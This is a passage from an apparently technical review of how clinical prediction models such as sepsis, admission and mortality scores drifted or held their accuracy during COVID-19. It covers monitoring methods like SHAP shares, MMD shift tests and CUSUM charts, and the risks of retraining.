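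The index ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as similar scores rank other patients, and NEWS2 was of some use, especially over short periods. But in April 2020, hospitals did not know where each score would fail. Doctors had no published figure for how many patients would deteriorate without ever reaching a high score on the index. This mattered more when they used the index to decide whom to send home than when they used it to decide whom to see first.

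The flaw in NEWS2 was easier to find because its points table is public. Anyone could see from the table that a rising oxygen flow added no points, without waiting for the outcomes of hundreds of patients. Doctors could not check the index this way. They knew the need for oxygen was an input, but not how much the score would rise if a patient went from 2 litres a minute to 15. Epic could have calculated this, and it gave customers a regularly updated white paper on using the model for COVID-19. Researchers outside Epic had to compare scores with outcomes, and the full Michigan study did not appear in a journal until July 2021.

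The Michigan study estimated how often the score misses patients, which the College's advice did not. If Epic had published the index's equations, as the physicians in Undark asked, the researchers might have been able to work out which patients to check first, but such a study would still have been necessary.

The College's warning has not changed how oxygen is scored. The November 2025 charts in OxSTaR's *NEWS documents* still add 2 points for any amount of oxygen. *Oxygen therapy in early warning scores*, a systematic review, notes that the national scores in Ireland, New Zealand and Australia also score oxygen as yes or no, despite continued calls to change this.

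## Models whose accuracy mostly held

Four models ranked patients about as well during the pandemic as in earlier tests, or only slightly worse. They predicted emergency admissions in Southampton, deaths after surgery in Munich, blood culture results in Amsterdam and a hospital infection in Michigan. The Southampton and Munich teams tested their models on stored records, and the Amsterdam and Michigan teams ran theirs on live data but hid the scores from clinicians. The studies therefore measured accuracy but not the effect of alerts on staff or patients.

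### Emergency admissions in Southampton

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, built a model that estimates whether Southampton General Hospital will admit a patient newly arrived in its emergency department. The model uses gradient-boosted trees, with inputs that include age, complaint, vital signs, past conditions and whether the patient walked in or came by ambulance. They trained it on 40,309 visits from April 2019 onwards and tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 and on 4,726 visits between the lockdown and the end of April.

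The Southampton model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 after it, a modest drop but too large to be chance. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a similar model's AUROC varied by more than this over six years of testing, between 0.844 and 0.887.

Some of the drop may have occurred because people with minor injuries, who are easy to rank, largely stopped coming, rather than because the model got worse. Duckworth and colleagues could not separate this effect from a change in which patients the hospital admitted. Comparing the AUROC for ambulance arrivals alone before and after the pandemic began would have helped distinguish the two.

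Another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, improved at Southampton because a larger share of patients now needed admission. The curve plots PPV (also called precision) against sensitivity (also called recall) at every possible threshold, and the area under it is roughly the average PPV. But with the threshold set to catch 75% of admissions, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of the patients who went home.

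### Tracking what drives the predictions

Duckworth and colleagues also looked for a way to detect drift without outcome data. They used SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction.

Suppose a model gives the average patient a 30% chance of admission and one woman 70%, because she came by ambulance and is breathing fast. The prediction would be 50% based on the ambulance alone and 40% based on the breathing alone. Adding the ambulance first raises the prediction by 20 points, and adding it after the breathing raises the prediction by 30, so the ambulance's SHAP value is the average, 25 points. The same method gives fast breathing 15 points. The two values add up to the 40-point difference between her prediction and the average patient's. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order.

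When more patients need admission, all SHAP values grow. To correct for this, the team converted each patient's values to shares (here 62.5% for the ambulance and 37.5% for breathing) and averaged the shares by week.

The share for breathing rate peaked in December 2019, probably because of flu, and again in March 2020. The share for mode of arrival rose as walk-in patients disappeared, and it stayed high. The patient's main complaint became less important. The hospital had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff often entered something vague such as "unwell adult".

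A hospital can calculate these shares as soon as the model produces scores, and large changes in an input the model barely uses won't set off an alarm. In March 2020, the shares changed before the AUROC had clearly fallen. But the AUROC never fell by much, so the method gave an early warning of a small problem. The shares can also change for harmless reasons. Nurses recorded vital signs for more patients during the pandemic, which alone could have raised the share for breathing rate.

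SHAP values describe how a model uses its inputs, so they don't measure whether its predictions are right. If the risk of sepsis associated with a fever changed, a given patient's SHAP values would stay the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that tracking these values detected changes in the inputs better than the best rival methods, but cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that if accuracy falls while the shares hold steady, this relation must have changed. That inference is too strong, because a weekly average can hold steady while the mix of patients changes.

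The Control Tower dashboard in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* shows how far each input has moved from the training data in the past two weeks, next to that input's importance in the original model, so staff can start with the changes most likely to matter. In *ShapShift*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) explain a change in a model's average prediction by dividing that change among subgroups that have grown or shrunk. They haven't tested the method in a working hospital, but at Penn it could have estimated how much of the fall in scores came from patients without blood tests.

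### A rare outcome in Munich

About 1% of the surgical patients in the Munich studies died in hospital. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, the AUROC of a gradient-boosted model trained on earlier patients fell from 0.951 before the pandemic to 0.914 in April and May 2020. The area under its precision-recall curve fell by about half, from 0.144 to 0.074. Unlike at Southampton, a change in how often the outcome occurred can't explain this drop, because the death rate rose slightly.

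The two measures diverge because far more patients survive than die. Of the 2,251 patients in the first wave, 22 died. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the model flagged 17 of the 22 and also 236 of the 2,229 survivors, for a PPV of 6.7%. Before the pandemic its specificity had been 92.7%, and at that rate it would have flagged only 163 survivors, for a PPV of 9.4%. Specificity fell by only 3.3 percentage points, but the drop applied to more than 2,000 survivors. If half the patients had died, the same drop would have lowered the PPV only from 91% to 88%.

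Such a change barely affects the AUROC. Suppose a threshold flags 10 patients who will die and 50 survivors, a PPV of 17%. Then another 50 survivors move above those 10 patients in the ranking. To flag the same 10, the hospital now also has to flag 100 survivors, and the PPV drops to 9%. But only 500 of the roughly 49,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived have changed order, so the AUROC falls by 0.01.

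In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) warn that such false alarms could fill high-dependency beds with patients who don't need them. At the threshold above, the loss of specificity would have added about one false alarm a day.

The evidence for the drop in precision-recall area is weaker than it looks because it rests on 22 deaths. The published 95% confidence interval for the first wave, 0.064 to 0.086, matches the result of a standard formula with all 2,251 patients as the sample size. But the area is an average over the patients who died. With 22 as the sample size, the formula gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.28, which includes the earlier value of 0.144.

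Kagerbauer and colleagues trained 269 models of several types on the hospital's data from 2014 to 2019. Between the first three months of 2020 and the first wave, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and the average precision-recall area from 0.22 to 0.07. They tested every model on the same 22 deaths, so the number of models makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The starting precision-recall area of 0.22 was also unusually high, compared with an average of 0.12 on patients from 2014 to 2019 whom the team had held back from training.

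They then tried to make the models more robust in advance by giving older data less weight, training only on the last six months of 2019, or rescaling the numerical inputs. None of these measures prevented the decline, which is unsurprising because the training data still all came from before the pandemic.

The earlier Munich study also offers weak evidence against retraining too soon. After the first wave, a model retrained with data from that wave had a precision-recall area of 0.052, while the old model, left unchanged, recovered to 0.150. But the two models seem to have been tested on different numbers of deaths. The retrained model's sensitivity for that period, 46.2% with an interval of 19.2% to 74.9%, is what 6 correct flags out of 13 deaths would give, whereas the old model's figures fit all 61 deaths. First-wave patients also made up only 2% of the new training data, so they are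 unlikely to have made the model much worse. It is still sensible to run the old and new models side by side for a while, as the researchers advise.

### Control charts in Amsterdam

Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) tested a model that predicts whether a blood culture from an emergency patient will come back positive, in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*. The model is meant to spare low-risk patients the test. From October 2021 to September 2022, it ran silently in the record system of Amsterdam University Medical Centers and scored 3,035 visits.

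The team tracked the model's performance with control charts, which plot a measure each month between upper and lower limits based on how much it normally varies. A point outside the limits suggests that something has changed. The charts covered the AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not). All three measures stayed within their limits throughout.

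The hospital's COVID-19 rules and treatment changed monthly from early 2022, and the share of patients admitted went outside its limits. About 11% of the patients had COVID-19, a disease absent from the model's training data.

However, the charts could have detected only a large decline. The monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without setting off an alarm. With about 34 positive cultures a month, chance alone typically moves it by about 0.05, so a drop like Southampton's would have gone unnoticed. Cumulative sum charts, which add up small deviations over time, are better at detecting such a drop. The average AUROC for the whole year is more reassuring, because at 0.78 it was within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from the model's earlier tests.

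The steady Brier score of 0.10, which Schinkel and colleagues also take as a sign of good calibration, is weak evidence for it. Since 13.4% of the cultures were positive, assigning every patient a 13.4% risk would have scored 0.116, almost as good.

### Time and data pipeline in Michigan

A model can also do worse in live use because the hospital's computers supply different data from those its developers used. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect separately from the effect of changes over time. The team's model at the University of Michigan estimates inpatients' daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They ran it silently from July 2020 to June 2021 on 26,864 hospital stays, of which 188 led to an infection.

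They had already tested the model on stored data from the year before. When the live year ended, they extracted the data for the same 26,864 stays again, this time from the research database. They could then split the gap between the first test and the live results into two parts:

gap = (stored 2019–20 − stored 2020–21) + (stored 2020–21 − live 2020–21)

The first bracket compares data from the same source in different years, and the second compares data from the same patients with only the pipeline changed.

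| | Stored, 2019–20 | Stored, 2020–21 | Live, 2020–21 | Effect of time | Effect of pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.005 better | 0.016 worse |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.023 worse | 0.003 worse |

The pipeline therefore accounted for the whole loss of AUROC, but the loss was tiny and its confidence interval (−0.033 to 0.056) includes zero.

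The live data differed from the stored data in several ways. Doctors cancel or change drug orders after entering them, and the flags that mark laboratory results as abnormal can appear up to a day after the results. The live system also failed to run on 10 days. To find out which differences mattered, the team replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the stored version. Over the first half of the year, replacing the record of past medicines helped most, raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787.

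Hospitals can fix some of these problems. Ötles and colleagues replaced drug orders with records of doses given, which change less. But stored data also contain corrections that had not yet been made while the patient was on the ward, so some of the accuracy a model shows on stored data could not be achieved in live use. The Southampton and Munich results may therefore be too favourable.

The model's Brier score worsened from 0.163 in the first year to 0.186 later. Only 0.7% of patients became infected, so giving everyone a risk of 0.7% would have scored about 0.007. The model's risk scores were therefore far too high to read as probabilities even in the first year. Because almost no one had the infection, the rise in the Brier score must mean that uninfected patients received higher risk scores than before. With a fixed threshold, that produces more false alarms, and the PPV did fall, from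 3.6% in the first test to 2.6% in live use.

The comparison doesn't isolate the pandemic's effect, because the first year ran to the end of June 2020 and included the first wave. Ötles and colleagues separately compared months in 2019 and 2020 and found slightly higher AUROCs during the pandemic. They suspect that stricter precautions prevented many infections between patients, so the remaining cases depended more on the patient's own susceptibility, which is easier to predict from a record.

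### Why these models seemed to hold

Much of the difference between these models and the ones that drifted depends on which measure is used. The veterans' score kept its AUROC but lost 22% of its PPV. The Munich model also lost 22% of its PPV at a fixed threshold, from 8.6% to 6.7%, and the Michigan infection model lost 28%. The causes differ, because the outcome became rarer among veterans but not in Munich or Michigan. Still, a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have found little wrong with any of the three.

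In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rezk (2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on stored data from two German hospitals. Rezk works for Dedalus HealthCare, which developed the models. Their AUROCs did not change significantly through 2021. At one hospital, however, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was the same in both years. As the model missed about the same proportion of cases throughout, its PPV must have fallen by almost a third. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and Rezk attributes it to patient records growing longer. At the other hospital, the alert rate barely changed.

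The availability of inputs also matters. Penn's cancer model relied on blood tests that outpatients could skip for months. The Southampton model, by contrast, scores people whom a nurse has just assessed, and the Amsterdam model runs only once the record contains at least a fifth of the vital signs and a fifth of the laboratory results it needs. Some models also faced little change. In *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction*, a model of infections in rehabilitation patients kept an AUROC of about 0.71 on data from 2020 to 2025, but neither the infection rate nor the main inputs had changed significantly.

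It is harder to tell how much the predicted outcome contributed. Death and laboratory results are less open to dispute than a diagnosis of sepsis. Admissions, however, can change when beds are short, because hospitals may send home patients they would normally keep.

Some of the studies may have ended too soon. Southampton's pandemic data cover less than six weeks. At Penn, the clearest fall in flags came only in June 2020, so a study of the same length there would have missed it. Models for COVID-19 also lost accuracy late. Fridgeirsson (2025) found that simple scores developed for influenza worked unexpectedly well for COVID-19 from the start. Their discrimination then fell by about 0.07 between the winter of 2020–21 and early 2023, as vaccines, treatments and the virus changed. In *The influence of the dynamic context of the pandemic* (2024), a model of hospital deaths among older COVID-19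 patients performed slightly worse in the second and third waves and much worse in the fourth.

Published cases are a poor guide to how often models failed. Schinkel and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2023 and found few studies of drift in clinical models, most of them about retraining. Researchers had reason to investigate a flood of alerts, as they did at Michigan, but little reason to write a paper about a model that worked normally through 2020. Stability may also be overreported, because the developers of the Amsterdam, Michigan infection and German models evaluated their own work and had an interest in finding it stable. Estimating the failure rate would require a list of all the models that hospitals were running in early 2020, and none of these studies started from one.

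## Detecting shift without outcomes in seven Toronto hospitals

A hospital cannot check a prediction until it knows what happened to the patient, which took 180 days at Penn. A monitor that needs only incoming patients' data could raise an alarm much sooner. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested such a monitor on the records of 143,049 general medicine patients at seven hospitals in and around Toronto. They trained a model on hospital stays from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use day by day from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19.

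An early warning would be less useful for the Toronto model than for Penn's. The Toronto model predicts death in hospital within the next two weeks, so a monitor that waited for outcomes would lag by only two weeks, plus the time hospitals need to collect and report them.

### From predicted risks to an alarm

The model is a recurrent neural network that processes a hospital stay one day at a time, carrying information forward from earlier days. It takes daily averages of 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, and makes its first prediction 24 hours after admission.

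Two groups of patients are hard to compare on 91 inputs over several days because some inputs will always differ by chance. The team therefore summarized each patient by the model's predicted risk. Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed this idea in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) and called it black box shift estimation because it requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

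On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the model flagged 80% of those who deteriorated and 10% of those who stayed stable. With a prevalence of 10%, it flagged 17% of all patients. Suppose it now flags 24%. If sick and stable patients look as they did before, the new prevalence q has to satisfy

0.24 = 0.80q + 0.10(1 − q)

which gives q = 20%. The ward can tell that deterioration has become twice as common without waiting for a single outcome. Lipton and colleagues prove that the method works even with an inaccurate or badly calibrated model, as long as the model flags the two groups at different rates.

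Subasri and colleagues did not estimate the prevalence. They tested only whether the distribution of predicted risks had changed, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the form given by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, it is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are two different reference patients, y and y′ are two different recent patients, and k measures how similar two patients are:

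k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / σ)

The similarity is 1 for identical patients and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant σ is the median distance between patients. If the two groups come from the same population, patients are about as similar across groups as within them, and MMD² is close to zero.

For example, suppose two reference patients have predicted risks of 10% and 20%, and two recent patients have predicted risks of 40% and 60%. The median of the six pairwise distances between these risks is 0.25. The similarity is 0.96 between the reference patients, 0.85 between the recent patients and 0.61 on average across the two groups, so MMD² = 0.96 + 0.85 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.59.

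A permutation test checks whether 0.59 is unusual by shuffling the patients between the groups and repeating the calculation. Four patients can form two pairs in only three ways, and the other two give −0.29 and −0.30. The real grouping has the highest value, but that would happen by chance one time in three. The p-value is therefore 0.33, too high to justify an alarm, even though the recent patients' risks are three times as high. With hundreds of patients in each group, a much smaller difference would be enough to justify one.

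Subasri and colleagues chose this combination after trying several others on artificial shifts, which they made by adding random noise to the data or swapping inputs. Rabanser and colleagues had also found, in experiments with images, that a model's outputs were the best summary overall, but that simpler comparisons of one output at a time worked about as well as the MMD.

### April 2020 and the pandemic as a whole

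The monitor detected no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier patients. When they moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time, it detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

Dilution can explain the difference. Suppose the pandemic period lasts six months and only the April patients, a sixth of the total, differ from earlier ones. Mixing them with five months of ordinary patients shrinks the distance between the pandemic and earlier averages to a sixth, and MMD², which is the square of that distance, to a thirty-sixth. The larger sample also reduces random variation in MMD², but only to about a sixth, so a shift that is obvious in April can go undetected over the full six months.

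A short window includes fewer patients, and the monitor worked best with 1,000 stays per test. Over the whole study, the seven hospitals together averaged about 500 new patients every two weeks, or about 70 each, so an average hospital in the group would need several months to collect 1,000 stays on its own.

Daily testing also produces false alarms. The simulation covers 550 days, so even if nothing had changed, a threshold of P < .05 would raise an alarm on about 27 days and a threshold of .01 on five or six. Neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 days, so these false alarms would come in runs and look like real shifts. The April alarm is probably not false, because it coincides with a known upheaval. But the paper's main text does not report how often the monitor raised an alarm in the quiet year before, which a hospital considering one would want to know.

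The team also found two shifts at a single hospital, one in 2015 and one in 2018, when doctors changed how often they ordered blood tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, which helps to rule out blood clots. (The paper is inconsistent about which change came first.) The monitor detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, in February 2015.

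The number of orders plausibly mattered more than the method of measurement, since an order often reflects a doctor's concern. But a monitor that uses only predicted risks can't detect a change in an input unless the change alters those risks, so the troponin result may simply mean that the model gave troponin little weight.

Subasri and colleagues call the shifts they detected harmful because the AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, or both fell. The evidence for some of this harm is weak. After the BNP change, the largest drop in AUROC they report, 0.26, was among patients with diseases of the nervous system, for whom a heart failure test should matter less than for most. Chance variation in a small group of patients is a more likely explanation than the test. The margins of error don't rule this out, because they appear to reflect differences between five training runs of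 the same network, not between samples of patients.

Whether a shift counts as harmful can also depend on the performance measure. When the team trained a model at community hospitals and applied it to academic ones, its AUROC for patients under 65 rose by 0.07 while the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26.

### The same alarm for different causes

The calculation on the invented ward assumed that sick and stable patients look as they did before. Without that assumption, flags may rise from 17% to 24% while the prevalence stays at 10%, because a new virus gives many stable patients a fever and raises their scores. The model then flags 80 patients correctly and 160 wrongly, so the PPV is 33%. If the prevalence has doubled instead, the PPV is 67%. Both cases produce 240 flags, and if the scores are distributed in the same way, the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

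Michigan's sepsis alerts had the same two possible explanations. This kind of monitor would have shown the committee only that the scores had changed, which the nurses had already noticed.

It can also miss a change in the outcome that does not affect the scores. The VA model's mean predicted risk did not change between 2016 and 2020, although hospitalisation or death had become a fifth less common. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different monitor, which triggers retraining without using outcomes. On simulated, financial and web-traffic data, the monitor came close to the accuracy of constant retraining with far fewer updates. It did much worse on heart recordings, where the relation between inputs and diagnosis changed, and the paper suggests that the trigger may respond too weakly or too late in such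 cases.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, reached a more favourable conclusion from the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. They grouped the years from 2008 to 2019 by how similar the data were, and separately by how well models trained in one year predicted deaths in another. The two groupings were significantly associated, with a break around the time the hospital changed to a new system of diagnosis codes. But the association largely reflects that one change in twelve years, so it is weak evidence that the next shift in the data will also affect accuracy.

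### Harmless changes in chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto. Their study is not independent of the Toronto experiment, because the studies share several authors and two of the seven Toronto hospitals belong to Trillium.

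The model checked each X-ray for 14 findings. The monitor applied the MMD to these 14 outputs together with a summary of the image, a list of 512 numbers from a second network. It raised an alarm some time after COVID-19 arrived and again after the first wave ended. The model's average AUROC barely changed throughout.

The second alarm went off because Kore and colleagues compared each batch of X-rays with one from shortly before, so a return to normal counted as a change. A moving reference can also miss a slow change, because the reference changes along with the patients.

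The steady AUROC offers only limited reassurance. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC could reflect how well the model recognised a shadow on the lung, but not how well it handled the new disease. A program had also extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and the program's accuracy may have changed when the reports began to describe unfamiliar cases.

The monitor could miss even a large change in the mix of patients. Kore and colleagues tested it by replacing part of one of two samples with men. With 500 X-rays per sample, it raised no alarm even when half of the sample was replaced. With 4,000, it needed a replacement of 40%. It was also far more sensitive to some groups than to others. At 4,000 X-rays, an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, but it took an extra 30% of patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain why.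 That is a weakness for a hospital worried about another disease that mainly endangers older people.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, showed that an alarm can correctly detect a change that does not affect a model's accuracy. Before an X-ray model gives its answer, it reduces the image to a long list of numbers and combines them with fixed weights. Suppose the final step adds two numbers. If one rises by 3 and the other falls by 3, the list changes but the answer stays the same. The researchers made this kind of change in two models with 1,024 such numbers. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor of the outputs never did, and accuracy was unaffected.

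The researchers then altered real X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor reacted in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average shift in the predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much the Brier score would worsen, but a poor guide to the loss of AUROC. The internal numbers predicted that loss better. In 22 of 60 cases, a measure of calibration improved. Both models had failed the team's minimum standard for accuracy, although two better models later gave the same result in the test with harmless changes.

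Rabanser and colleagues suggest following up an alarm by training a second model to tell recent cases from reference cases. Experts then label only the recent cases that this model separates most clearly from the reference cases. If the original model is wrong about many of them, the shift is probably harmful. Radiologists could label X-rays within a day. But if the original model predicts death within two weeks, no expert can supply the correct label in advance, so the hospital would still have to wait for the outcome.

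### Retraining after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues also used their monitor to decide when to retrain the model. Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings were 120 days between updates, data from the previous 60 days and an alarm threshold of P < .01. But only about four updates fit into 18 months at that interval, and the paper describes no separate period for choosing the settings, so the settings may suit those months better than others.

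According to the paper, retraining raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with a model left unchanged during the pandemic. This can't be an ordinary difference between two working models, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Even if the retrained model was perfect, the unchanged one would have had only 0.56, close to chance. Yet the paper reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for different diagnoses among test patients from 2019 and 2020. If the retrained model had reached 0.87, the unchanged one would have had 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

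The decimal point may be misplaced, since a gain of 0.044 would be close to the 0.04 that the team gained by training on all seven hospitals together. The figure could also be in percentage points, which would make the gain negligible. Or the unchanged model may have performed very badly in a few two-week windows with very few deaths. The reported P value of .007 can't show which explanation is right, because the test uses only the order of the values and could give the same result for a gain a tenth as large. The result supports the claim that retraining helped, but not any particular estimate of how much.

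*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer account of what updating can achieve. The researchers built models of 28-day survival using data from COVID-19 patients admitted to a New York hospital group in the first weeks of the pandemic, then followed 25,677 later patients until spring 2022. After outcomes were known, their system checked calibration in groups of 2,000 patients and updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points.

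Without updates, the main model's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.77 in an early test to 0.76, but the average gap grew from 5 to 12 points. Survival had also risen by 12 points, from 77% to 89%, so most of the error probably came from deaths becoming rarer. The simplest remedy is to add one constant to the log odds of every prediction. Using the formula for a change in prevalence, a predicted 20% risk of death would fall to about 9%. Adding a constant reduced the gap to 2 points, and refitting all the weights reduced it to 1.4. None of the updates improved the AUROC.

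The drawback was a delay of 28 days, plus the time it took for enough patients to accumulate. At the average rate over those two years, 2,000 patients took about eight weeks to arrive, though far less during a wave. Levy and colleagues note that simulations that leave out the wait for outcomes make updating look better than it could be in practice.

Retraining on a fixed schedule is even simpler because it needs no alarm. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated this over five years at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Their model predicts how many beds the hospital will need each day, about 38 on average, by adding up the admission probabilities of all the children who arrive that day.

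| Retraining | Mean AUROC | Mean daily error, in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.9 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly. At longer intervals, the error did not grow steadily. Retraining every six months did slightly better than every three, and every two years slightly better than yearly, so it probably mattered whether an update fell just before or just after a change. The largest change came in early 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19. By 2024, the model that the team never retrained was wrong by more than ten beds a day.

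*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, from another Perth hospital, found no difference between retraining every three months and every six. Both schedules reduced the daily error from 7.4 beds to between 4 and 4.5, but the error still rose over the six years. Each update used all the data since 2016, so the most recent patients made up only a small share of the training data.

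A model's accuracy can also trigger updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study of kidney injury after heart procedures, in which a system monitored a model's performance for six years, recalibrating the model twice and retraining it once. That model was better calibrated than one retrained every year.

### What automatic retraining can damage

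A neural network that trains on new patients can lose what it learned from earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In the Toronto experiment, longer training on recent data caused both forgetting and overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in a small sample. Sixty days of data included roughly 2,200 patients, only some of whom died. The team saw a similar effect across hospitals. The more they trained a model on patients from community hospitals, the worse it did on patients from academic hospitals.

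A model retrained during a pandemic must also work when ordinary patients return, but the Toronto data end in August 2020, too early to show how the retrained model would have performed on them. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a model that outlines a layer of the eye. The model worked on healthy eyes but failed on diseased ones, and the researchers had to ask how to teach it to handle the disease without making it worse on healthy eyes. The paper calls for careful validation of updated models, which in this case would mean testing the model on both kinds of eye.

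Retraining is also least useful just after a sudden change, because the relevant data do not exist yet. If the Toronto model had retrained on 15 April 2020 with the previous 60 days of data, about half of those days would have fallen before mid-March, and many outcomes from the last two weeks would still have been missing. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* makes the same point about drug safety warnings. Staff can rewrite a fixed rule the day a warning is issued, but a model that learns from past cases has no examples of the new practice yet.

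Feedback loops are harder to detect because they arise when a model influences treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk, the model alerts their doctors, and early treatment halves the number who deteriorate, from 40 to 20. A model retrained on these records would give similar patients a risk of 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop, treatment comes later, and 40 of the next 100 such patients deteriorate. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such updates may remove useful signals from a model because it worked.

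The loop can also reinforce a model's predictions. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the death confirms the prediction, and every retraining strengthens it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that such a model can stay accurate after deployment while it harms patients, so checking its AUROC or monitoring its inputs might not reveal the harm. The Toronto simulation could not reveal either kind of loop because it ran on stored records and no doctor acted on the model's scores.

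## Detecting drift from outcomes when treatment changes them

The Toronto monitor could not show whether a model's predictions still came true. To find that out, a hospital has to compare the predictions with outcomes. Statisticians have had a tool for such comparisons, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, since the 1950s. But a hospital can't update the chart until the outcomes are known, and staff change those outcomes when they act on the model's warnings.

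### How the chart works

The chart is a running total, S, which a program updates whenever it learns a patient's outcome:

new S = max(0, old S + observed − expected − allowance)

Observed is 1 if the patient had the event and 0 if not, and expected is the predicted risk. The allowance is a small amount that lowers the total while the model is accurate. The reset at zero prevents a long period of good performance from hiding later problems. When the total reaches a set limit, the chart raises an alarm.

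Suppose a model gives every patient a 10% risk, but the true risk has risen to 15%. The hospital sets the allowance at 2.5 events per 100 patients, half of the increase it wants to detect, and the limit at 10. Every 100 patients have about 15 events instead of the predicted 10, and the excess of 5, minus the allowance, adds 2.5 to the total. At that rate the total would reach the limit after about 400 patients, but with random variation the average is nearer 320, because the total can't fall below zero. If the true risk is still 10%, the total tends to fall by 2.5 per 100 patients and stays near zero most of the time, but a chance cluster of events can still push it to 10.

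A higher limit makes false alarms rarer and real ones later. For this example, the averages are roughly:

| Limit | Patients between false alarms | Patients until the alarm if the true risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 800 | 130 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 320 |
| 15 | 140,000 | 520 |

The allowance also determines which changes the chart can reliably detect. If the true risk rises only to 12%, the total still tends to fall, and any alarm would be due to chance. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart for calibration that likewise requires the user to specify in advance which change to detect. A model can also start to predict too many events, as the veterans' score did, so a hospital needs a second chart that adds up expected minus observed events.

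Hospitals also can't simply copy each other's limits. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used CUSUM charts to track differences in error rates between patient groups for each of 16 simulated diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on which random sample of patients a chart followed than on the disease.

### Six more months

Suppose a clinic scores 100 patients a month with a six-month mortality model like Penn's, and the true risk rises as in the example. The clinic needs four months to see 400 patients and another six to learn what happened to the last of them. The alarm comes ten months after the change, when the clinic has scored 1,000 patients with a faulty model.

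A clinic ten times as large would see its 400 patients in 12 days, but it would still wait more than six months. Halving the limit would shorten the smaller clinic's wait by about two months, but false alarms would then come every eight months on average instead of every ten years.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

The feedback loops that can spoil retraining also distort monitoring. If a warning leads to successful treatment, the record shows a high predicted risk and no event, just as it would for a false alarm. Researchers use the term performativity for cases where a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict.

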